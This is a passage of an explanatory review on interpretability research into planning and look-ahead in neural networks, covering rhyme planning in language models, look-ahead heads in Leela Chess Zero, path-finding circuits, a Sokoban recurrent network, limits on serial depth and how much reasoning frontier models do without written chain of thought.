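A more basic problem with every experiment that intervenes at the last word of the first line is that the intervention can change the rhyme even if the model has no plan. Suppose a researcher steers the hidden state at "brick" towards "-ain". A model that doesn't plan would generate most of the second line without representing the rhyme, then attend back to "brick" near the end, where the steered state resembles "pain", and output "rain". The intervention has much the same effect as typing a different word into the prompt.

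This is clearest in early layers, where the state is still close to a plain representation of the word. Ma and Rui list successful patches in the first few layers, such as one that replaces "fright" with "fear". These patches show that the model needs information about which word to rhyme with, as does any model that can rhyme.

An effect at the newline is more suggestive of planning because the newline has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved information about the rhyme there. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and also to the newline after the first line of an "-ight" couplet. It doesn't respond to the newline after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond specifically to the newline, which is consistent with the failure of newline steering in that family.

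However, Ma and Rui's five heads copy a cue from the last word to the newline. Their experiment shows that this cue determines the rhyme, but not that the model has chosen a word or is writing towards one. The prompts they list also include the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model couldn't adapt the beginning of the line to a new rhyme.

Whether any of this counts as planning depends on the definition:

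| What the experiment finds | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the coming rhyme at the newline, but patching there has no effect | No planning | Forward planning, but not successful |
| Changing the sound at the end of the first line changes the last word | Forward planning | The forward half of successful planning |
| The same change also makes the line lead up to the new rhyme | Latent planning | Successful planning |

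Ma and Rui define a causally active planning site as any position and layer where patching substantially redirects the rhyme. Taken literally, this definition makes the last word of the first line a planning site in nearly every model they tested. But they describe those models as conditioning on the rhyme word, and only Gemma-3-27B as forming a new planning site. The distinction is sensible, but it comes from how they interpret the two positions, not from their definition.

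The definitions are loosest in the second row of the table. Hanna and Ameisen treat the rhyme features at the end of Qwen-3's first line as a forward plan because they cause a rhyming word several tokens later. But the same features also describe the word the model has just read, and an improvising model would need them too. Only the third row clearly separates planning from improvisation, and even there a model could qualify by preparing a word or two ahead. Maar and colleagues' claim of universality holds if we accept such short-range preparation as planning, but it doesn't establish that a billion-parameter model has already selected a rhyme word when it begins the line.

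The most direct way to tell a plan from a cue is to look for a specific word that isn't in the prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues tried something similar in the two models that respond at the newline, steering between "light" and "night" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words fit the rhyme, so a change in the rhyme sound can't explain a shift from one to the other. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than the same method achieved with whole rhyme families. They built the steering vectors from first lines that strongly suggested one of the two words, so the vectors may partly reflect a topic, such as darkness, rather than a chosen word.

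Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge as models grow, and Hanna and Ameisen's features for phrases like "in the night" are consistent with this. Haiku's couplet would fit this trend if Haiku is larger than these models, as Jacopin assumes, but Anthropic hasn't published its size. The largest open model in these studies, Llama-3.1-70B, doesn't continue the trend at the newline. Ma and Rui's patching can't show whether it chooses a word early and stores it elsewhere, because they tested which rhyme the model used, not which word it was preparing.

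## Look-ahead in a chess-playing transformer

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine whose neural network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. The square where a piece will land two moves from now is therefore already in the input, and researchers can test whether its hidden state affects the move the network chooses now. This makes look-ahead simpler to study in Leela than in a language model, where a rhyme word that has not yet been written has no token of its own and researchers have to work out where the model might store information about it.

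### One board, one move

The full engine combines the network with an external tree search, which explores many continuations and plays the move it has visited most. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the policy network without this search. The network takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. It has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and about 109 million parameters. Each move's score depends only on the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

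A bot that used only a slightly smaller network of this kind has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings. However, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested such networks in games with long time limits.

Planning could mean something different in Leela than in a language model. Leela's attention runs in both directions, so every square can attend to every other, and the order of the tokens doesn't represent time. Leela also evaluates each position from scratch, with no cache to carry a plan from one move to the next, so any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers. The original network also receives the seven previous positions, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without them.

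Hanna and Ameisen's definitions therefore only partly fit Leela. Forward planning requires a representation of a later move to cause that move, which can't happen in Leela because a separate pass produces the later move. But Leela can still do something close to backward planning by using a future move to choose the move that leads up to it.

The developers trained the network to reproduce how often a tree search visited each move in the current position. Representing a future move can help with this, but the network gains nothing by storing one for later use. Strong play isn't evidence of an internal search, because the tree search took place when the developers generated the training data, and the network may have learned to predict its results by simpler means.

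### Puzzles and altered boards

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a listed best line for both sides. The player makes the first and third moves of the line, and the opponent makes the second. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it decides to move the knight to g6.

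To find puzzles that probably require look-ahead, the researchers kept only those that Leela solved and a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

For activation patching, "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" pairs each position with a second board that differs in a way only a sophisticated player would notice. Each candidate board makes a small change to the original position, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. A candidate qualifies if it pushes Leela's probability for the original best move below 10% but barely lowers the weak network's. Among those, the paper uses the one that alters the weak network's overall preferences least.

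They then patched hidden states from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the damage by how much the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), fell.

In early layers, the altered square had the largest effect because it was the only difference between the two inputs. In late layers, the largest effect came from the first move's target square, where the network reads off the move's score. In the middle layers, the third move's target square became important. At layer 10, replacing its state reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. That effect averaged only 0.55. The comparison is strict because taking the maximum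 favours the other squares.

The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse.

### From the later move to the present one

If information about h4 influences a move to g6, some attention head has to carry it from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. They describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

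Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

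Other heads seem to help work out what a piece could do after a future move. Leela has dozens of heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move brought a rook to a square, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of that square, except to the square the rook came from. They tested this on puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect. This result is the hardest to explain by features of the present position alone, because the network seems to need the rook's possible moves from a square the rook has not yet reached.

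Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It receives the first move's target, t, and gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the hidden states of the two squares, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. An attention head makes the same kind of comparison between queries and keys. After layer 12, the probe identified the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. The probe's accuracy therefore can't come from the probe alone, but only the interventions show that Leela uses the information on that square.

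### How much depends on the choice of puzzles

These numbers come from positions that the researchers selected because look-ahead was likely. The researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and even strong human players judge many positions without calculating.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the two squares differed. For L12H12, the pattern reversed, and the link from the third move's target to the first move's target mattered less than the rest of the head.

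Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied this dependence by grouping puzzles by where their moves land. In group 112, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. In group 123, all three land on different squares. L12H12 was the most important head in group 112 but mattered less in the other groups, and no single head had a strong effect in group 123. L12H12 is therefore better understood as one mechanism for certain exchanges than as Leela's general look-ahead circuit.

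Cruz also extended the experiments to longer lines. Patching the target square of the fifth move, which is the player's third, affected the first move in most groups. The effect was largest when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had last moved to (11223), and smallest when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to (11233). The effects for the third move followed the same order, so the network seems to apply similar mechanisms at different distances. In some groups, L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move's target to the first's. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in other lines.

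Cruz concludes that Leela looks ahead as far as the seventh move. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, because patching had only a small effect and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. The evidence for look-ahead to the fifth move is stronger, at least in some kinds of position.

### What each layer would play

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because they needed to know which future moves to look for. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that Leela fails. They first asked which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after a given layer. To find out, they set the outputs of all later layers to zero and passed the result through the network's usual normalisation and output stages. This is a version of the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced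 for language models in 2020.

The result is a separate chess player for every layer. In a tournament between them, their ratings rose with depth, but not evenly. Layer numbers start at 0:

| Last layer in use | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The top-ranked move can change several times across the layers. In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g3 leads to checkmate with the player's next move. The knight move first ranks highest at layer 6, but at layers 9 and 10 a queen check that loses the queen ranks above it. The knight move leads again at layer 11, falls behind a quiet rook move with 52% probability at layer 12, and returns to first place at layer 13. In the final output, the knight move has 88% probability.

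Such late changes are common. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the typical correlation was negative in the early layers and stayed low until around layer 12, when it rose sharply. The results were nearly the same for only the moves that reached the top five at some layer. The entropy of the move probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, changed little. This suggests that the network reordered the moves in late layers rather than just concentrating probability on moves it already ranked highly, which complicates any comparison with gradient flow towards a single answer.

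The logit lens may exaggerate the disagreement. Later layers could convert the middle layers' information into a form that the output stage can use, so skipping them would make that information look absent. A decoder trained on each layer could correct for this, but the usual decoders are trained to match the final output, so they would hide the disagreement that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study. The middle layers' policies play better than those of the early layers, which suggests that the lens's readings are meaningful, if imperfect.

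### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for puzzles in which the winning move was Leela's top choice at some middle layer but not in its final output. They found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to find the player's remaining moves after being given the first one.

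Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead of the solution. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, many on the player's second move.

The experiments from the earlier study gave similar results on these positions, which suggests that look-ahead still works in them. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Probes for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Setting the key weight in L12H12 to zero again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one mate in two, it lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

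This shows that look-ahead is active, but not that it produced the solutions in the middle layers. Early layers tend to favour captures and checks, which are often correct in puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move, a queen sacrifice that is also a capture, already had a probability of 63% after the first layer. That is probably too early for the network to have calculated the moves that follow.

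Sandmann and colleagues ran a more direct test on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the L12H12 link displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Also cutting a similar link in another head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because the same information may reach the first move's target by other routes. Look-ahead therefore supports a sizeable share of the forgotten solutions, but the experiments don't establish that it produced most of them.

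### Why the last layers change the move

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final MLP could have displaced it.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour cautious moves. To test this, they used the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, which scores properties such as king safety and threats. For each legal move, they calculated how much a property would change, then averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability a layer gave it. Later layers placed more emphasis on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

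They then steered Leela away from its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They calculated which direction in the hidden states would most increase that preference, and pushed the states of all 64 squares the opposite way at layer 13. Leela then solved 92.4% of 10,000 general puzzles, up from 88.6%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had failed without steering, and failed 129 that it had solved. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Pushing the states in random directions had much less effect on the general puzzles.

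This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that steering only uncovers solutions the network had already computed, because steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that *no* layer had solved. Almost all forgotten solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, so making Leela less cautious should help even where it had not computed the winning line.

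The mistakes don't come from the training target. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They think Leela learned a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games and then applied it in rare positions where it doesn't.

The late layers are useful overall, since the full network is about 600 rating points stronger than the policy at layer 13. Miłosz and colleagues found a similar tension between tactics and overall play in a newer Leela network. Fine-tuning it on puzzles alone produced the largest tactical gains in their study but lowered its playing strength by about 260 rating points. A change that makes Leela miss a sacrifice can therefore still be part of a policy that wins more games.

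Solutions also appear and disappear in other Leela networks, including smaller ones, but Sandmann and colleagues tested the causes in only one.

### Look-ahead or search?

The experiments on single lines show that a future move can influence the current move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela also compares several lines, which search requires.

Cruz studied about 600 puzzles in which Leela had two competing first moves, each with a different follow-up. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Leela therefore seems to represent both lines in the same forward pass, and the follow-up in each affects which first move it chooses.

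However, this falls short of a comparison of the two lines. The move probabilities must sum to one, so weakening one move automatically makes the others more likely. L12H12 also seemed to process the lines independently, linking the third move to the first within each line but not across them. Some links did cross between lines, but only in a few positions that Cruz constructed by hand with two ways to force checkmate. The main results also come from small groups of puzzles, the smallest containing 36.

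Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They broke down its MLPs and attention layers into sparse features and traced which ones supported each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to excessive weight on defensive considerations around one of White's pawns. A search that played out both moves and compared the results would have chosen the checkmate.

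The forgotten puzzles provide broader evidence that a single forward pass of Leela is not a reliable substitute for searching even one move ahead. Leela has a second output that estimates each side's chances of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the player's position higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Comparing the ratings after both moves would therefore have corrected nearly all of these mistakes, but that would take a separate forward pass for each resulting position.

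If stronger play came from searching further ahead within the forward pass, longer lines might also depend more on the deep layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested something close to this in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the influence of the attention heads towards deeper layers, even for quiet moves. The shift was larger for winning puzzle moves, but the extra shift was no greater for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one. This is only indirect evidence about Leela, because Maia-3 is a different network trained on human games.

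Current evidence best supports the view that Leela looks ahead along a few candidate lines in parallel, and that the final softmax turns their scores into a choice. One could call this a very shallow form of search. But nobody has shown Leela extending a line step by step, as the Sokoban agent appears to do, or using the estimated value of a later position to update the estimate for an earlier one.

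Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. This uncertainty matters more for the claim that Leela searches than for the claim that it looks ahead. Even if Leela has only learned a pattern, it still uses a future move to choose the present one when it favours a knight move to g6 because of what a rook could later do on h4.

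## Path-finding circuits that work back from the goal

A small transformer can extend a path step by step within one forward pass, which no one has shown Leela to do. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a model with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Its input lists the edges of a tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the model must write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

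### Climbing one edge per layer

Suppose a tree has the edges A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and the model must get from A to E. Its input is the four pairs A B, A C, B D and C E, then the goal E and the start A. The correct first step is to C. As in the path-star task, working backward from the goal is easier, because at most one edge leads into each node.

In the first layer, the attention head copies the start of every edge to the position where the edge ends. The position of E in the edge list then holds the whole edge C→E. The last position in the input, where the model has to predict the next step, goes through these changes:

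| Layer | What the head does at the last position | Nodes collected there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal | A, E |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends at E and copies its start | A, E, C |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends at C and copies its start | A, E, C, A |

The chain has now reached A, the model's current node. It reached C just before A, so C is the next step. After the model writes C, the next pass copies the goal to the new last position and works back again, this time only from E to C. The model doesn't have to store the path because each pass can recompute it.

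Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. A deduction head searches for the edge that ends at the latest node in the chain and copies the node where that edge starts. The two-layer network that Huang and colleagues analysed takes one such step. In Brinkmann and colleagues' model, several successive layers each take a step, using the previous layer's result.

Linear probes support this account of the first layer. The F1 score for decoding an edge from the position where it ends rose from 0.11 before the layer to 1.00 after it, and the score for decoding the goal from the last position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

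The researchers tested this climbing with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input, chosen so that the two outputs should carry the same information if the hypothesis is right. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal, its outputs on any two trees with the same node in that position should be interchangeable. The researchers made such swaps for each head, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. A head that contributed nothing would also pass this test, but the attention patterns show attention moving up the tree one edge at a time.

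This circuit meets the backward half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, because the goal determines the nodes that lead up to it. The forward half is less interesting here, since the prompt names the goal and the model doesn't have to come up with it. The circuit isn't a search in the strict sense, because a tree has only one path back from the goal and so there are no alternatives to compare.

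### Paths that are too long to climb

The first layer stores the edges and copies the goal, so a network with L layers has L − 1 left for climbing. The six-layer model can therefore climb five edges in one pass. It still solves most problems with longer paths, using two other mechanisms.

One of them runs several chains in parallel. Some input positions, such as commas or nodes that the model has already copied elsewhere, hold no information the model still uses. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens, because the model uses them as working memory. In the early layers, it copies other nodes of the tree into them as subgoals and climbs the tree from each. The last position might then hold the path B→C→G, where G is the goal, while a register token holds A→E→B. Since both paths contain B, the model can join them and move up several edges at once.

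A probe could read these partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93. The researchers then replaced the register tokens' states with those from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, very little effect at five steps, and a large effect beyond that. We would expect this pattern if the model needs register tokens only for paths it can't climb directly.

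The model also has a fallback for when neither method gives an answer. Heads in the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, since a dead end can't lead to a distant goal. This wouldn't help in the A to E example, because B and C both have one child.

The analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upward, and the model uses different tokens for a node depending on whether it starts or ends an edge. These conditions make the circuit easier to identify but are not typical of ordinary language.

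### Writing steps down instead of using layers

A model that can write intermediate steps doesn't need a separate layer for each edge. Yang, Huang and colleagues prove in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to find paths in trees this way. To write the path from the goal to the root, the model needs only one attention head, which looks up the parent of the latest node. In the example, the model would trace the path from E to C to A.

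Writing the path from root to goal takes two heads. The model first writes the path backward from the goal, then reverses it. One head finds the next node, while the other tracks the current stage and switches direction at the root. The proof shows that gradient descent leads the two heads to divide the work this way, and that the method also works on trees the model hasn't seen.

The proof's setting is much simpler than an ordinary language model's. Each edge enters the network as one vector that already contains both nodes, so the model doesn't have to learn the first step of Brinkmann and colleagues' circuit. At every step, the model appends its output vector to the input instead of choosing a token. The proof therefore explains how training can produce backward chaining when the model outputs each step, but not how the six-layer model learned to do it within a single pass.

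General graphs are harder than trees because they contain loops and dead ends. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search by gradient flow on its weights, given carefully chosen training data. Depth-first search follows one branch until it fails, then goes back to try another. The transformer writes down every node it visits, including its retreats from dead ends. It therefore searches in the full sense of trying alternatives, but it does so in the text it writes.

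### Doubling the distance at every layer

A transformer can follow more than one edge per layer in a single pass. If each node has a list of the nodes reachable from it within two steps, a layer can join that list with the list of a node two steps away, extending it to four steps. The next layer can extend it to eight.

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found this method in small transformers they had trained to name the next node on the way to a goal. They traced which attention operations affected the answer and checked whether these joined lists of reachable nodes along the path. They found the pattern in trained models but not in an untrained one. The trained models often joined shorter lists than they could have, probably because the problems didn't require full doubling. These models have no causal mask, so every position can attend to every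 other.

Whether the models learned to search depended heavily on the training data. Most problems in random graphs require looking only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly at longer distances. Saparov and colleagues therefore constructed graphs with an even mix of distances and no useful shortcuts. Models trained on these graphs scored almost perfectly on all the test sets. A model that had seen distances of up to 12 steps also solved problems with 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

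The method became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and the share of eight-layer training runs that succeeded fell towards zero. The models probably had enough layers, since eight layers of doubling could in theory cover more than a hundred steps. Larger models didn't learn the task more reliably either. When Saparov and colleagues let the models write out a depth-first search, three layers were enough to learn it at every size tested, but the models still did worse on larger graphs. The researchers tested only small models, and acknowledge that much larger ones, or training that starts with easy problems, might do better.

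Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) partly explain such failures in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine whether two nodes are connected in graphs where the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most 3^L steps, or nine steps for two layers. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the model towards the correct algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it pushes the model towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node has. Removing the graphs beyond the limit from the training data led both simplified and standard transformers to learn the exact algorithm.

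### What a fixed number of layers rules out

However efficient the method, a single pass can perform only a limited number of operations that depend on one another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit by breaking the network down into basic operations with at most two inputs and counting the longest sequence in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, because one can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens of text and vectors of length D, the longest sequence in one pass grows at most in proportion to

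L × (log T + log D)

For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text. Doubling the length adds only 20 operations to more than 11,000, so a longer text gives the model more positions to work on in parallel but hardly any more steps in sequence.

These operations are single additions, multiplications and the like, so a bound of over 11,000 doesn't mean that the model can reason in 11,000 steps. The bound is more useful for comparing architectures. In a network that passes its state from one token to the next, the longest sequence can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, low-depth circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently, such as planning when actions have uncertain outcomes.

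After writing a token, the model can start again at the first layer with the result in its input, so the limit applies only to computation between written tokens. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the serial depth of this hidden computation has grown slowly in open models and mostly follows the number of layers.

### A Sokoban network that reuses its weights

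A recurrent network can avoid the limit by applying the same weights repeatedly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied one that plays Sokoban. Its three convolutional layers update each square of the board using the squares around it. Unlike a transformer, it has no attention. The network runs through its layers three times before every move and keeps its internal state for the next move.

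Most of the plan can be read directly from what Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, which are grids with one number for each square. In a channel for pushing right, a high number on a square means the network will push a box to the right once the box is there. Separate channels hold moves planned for much later, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.

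The network starts a path at each box and another at each target. Its weights then extend the first forward and the second backward, square by square, until the two meet. The weights favour straight lines over turns. When a path reaches a wall or other obstacle, the activations there become negative. The same weights carry these negative values back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace them. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

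The interventions strongly support this description. Removing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Removing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements made the network take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of cases.

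Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer has to learn the climbing step separately in each layer, so its number of layers limits how many steps it can take. The Sokoban network learns its extension step once and can repeat it for as long as the game allows. It solved 4.7% more puzzles when it could process the opening position ten times before moving. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 board by making the extension weights 1.4 times as strong, which kept longer paths from fading. The network can also abandon a blocked route and replace it, which is closer to search than anything researchers have found in the transformers described so far.

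### Block-stacking in language models

Evidence of similar planning in language models is much weaker. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging piles of coloured blocks one block at a time. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B to fill in the colours in a plan, which indicate, for example, which block to pick up and where to put it. The models correctly completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans, which had six steps and involved moving three blocks.

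Men and colleagues then selected 400 correct plans and trained probes on the hidden states. At the first step, a linear probe on Llama-2 predicted the colour in the second step 85% of the time and in the sixth step 51%. But the prompt contains both the initial and the goal arrangement, so the probe may have worked out part of the plan itself. The model attended mainly to the goal and the most recent steps.

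To test causation, the researchers hid the colours in all earlier steps from the model's attention and then revealed one step at a time. In Vicuna, revealing the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 24 percentage points. Men and colleagues conclude that the model isn't greedy, meaning that it prepares for more than its next action. But in Llama-2, the same change added only 4 points. A more basic problem is that even a model that chose each move separately would need the earlier steps to determine where the blocks are now. The experiment therefore shows that later moves depend on earlier ones, but not that the model prepared them in advance.

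### How many steps current models manage

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far language models can look ahead on path-star graphs without writing out intermediate steps. The model has to name only the first node on the arm that leads to the goal. The tree with A to E is a path-star graph with two arms of two nodes, but Xu and colleagues would exclude it as too easy, because the answer is right next to the goal and a single lookup is enough to find it.

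Each model trained on arms of only one length, so it couldn't learn from easier versions of the problem. The researchers counted a length as solved if the model did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of arms, which is a generous standard.

| Model | Longest arm solved |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |

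In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the path between the start and the goal and moved backward along it from layer to layer, but only where training had succeeded. Adding layers didn't raise the model's limit of three.

Finding the method seems harder than carrying it out. Language models trained on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, but some trained on arms of five could solve arms of up to eight. When the fine-tuned models failed on longer arms, they usually named a node on the correct arm that was too close to the goal, as if they had stopped tracing the path back too early. Once Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the backward path, it solved arms of 20 nodes after just 20 training updates.

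Newer models can handle longer chains. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made no mistakes on a test that requires up to ten lookups in a row, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%, according to the blog post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) Astra may still be unable to find a path of ten steps, because a lookup problem specifies where to start and what to follow, whereas a path-finding model has to discover that it should start from the goal.

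In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested models on questions that require recalling several facts in sequence. In one, the model must recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra always answered correctly, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. Subramani informally estimates the limit at about four or five steps for Astra and two or three for Sol, based on 24 questions, some of which may allow shortcuts.

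Researchers also measure hidden reasoning by how long people need for the same tasks. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate that GPT-5.5 can solve about half of the problems that take people three minutes, and that this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Their estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, based on adding ten imaginary sets of very long problems and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. Without these, the estimate is 2.5 hours.

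Such averages are weak evidence about planning because they also reflect knowledge and work that a model can do in parallel. Astra's estimated time was only 23 seconds on the Tower of London, a puzzle about reaching a target arrangement in few moves, and 37 seconds on chess puzzles. Meaningless filler also improves some results. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. Filler adds positions but no layers, so Astra may be using it much as Brinkmann and colleagues' model uses register tokens.

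Astra's architecture may be part of the reason for its progress. In *Astra*, Reece (2026) relays a report by The Information that the model is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist responded to concerns about this by saying that the depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A looped model still has a limit if the number of loops is fixed, but Subramani suggests that looping could make better use of the same depth, because facts that a model can retrieve only in its early layers would become available again on each loop. This would address the problem that Biran and colleagues found, where a model works out an intermediate answer too late in the pass to use it. Whether looping contributed to Astra's progress is still uncertain, since OpenAI attributes the improvement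 to a more intelligent model and not to recurrence, and a comparison between Astra and Sol can't separate the two.

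## How attention layers can carry out gradient descent on examples in the prompt

Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding model repeats one operation from layer to layer, climbing one edge each time. Attention layers can also repeat a step of gradient descent on worked examples in the prompt. Each layer changes the model's answer exactly as one such step would, while the network's weights stay fixed. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues derived this for a simplified form of attention in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), then found matching weights in small trained models.

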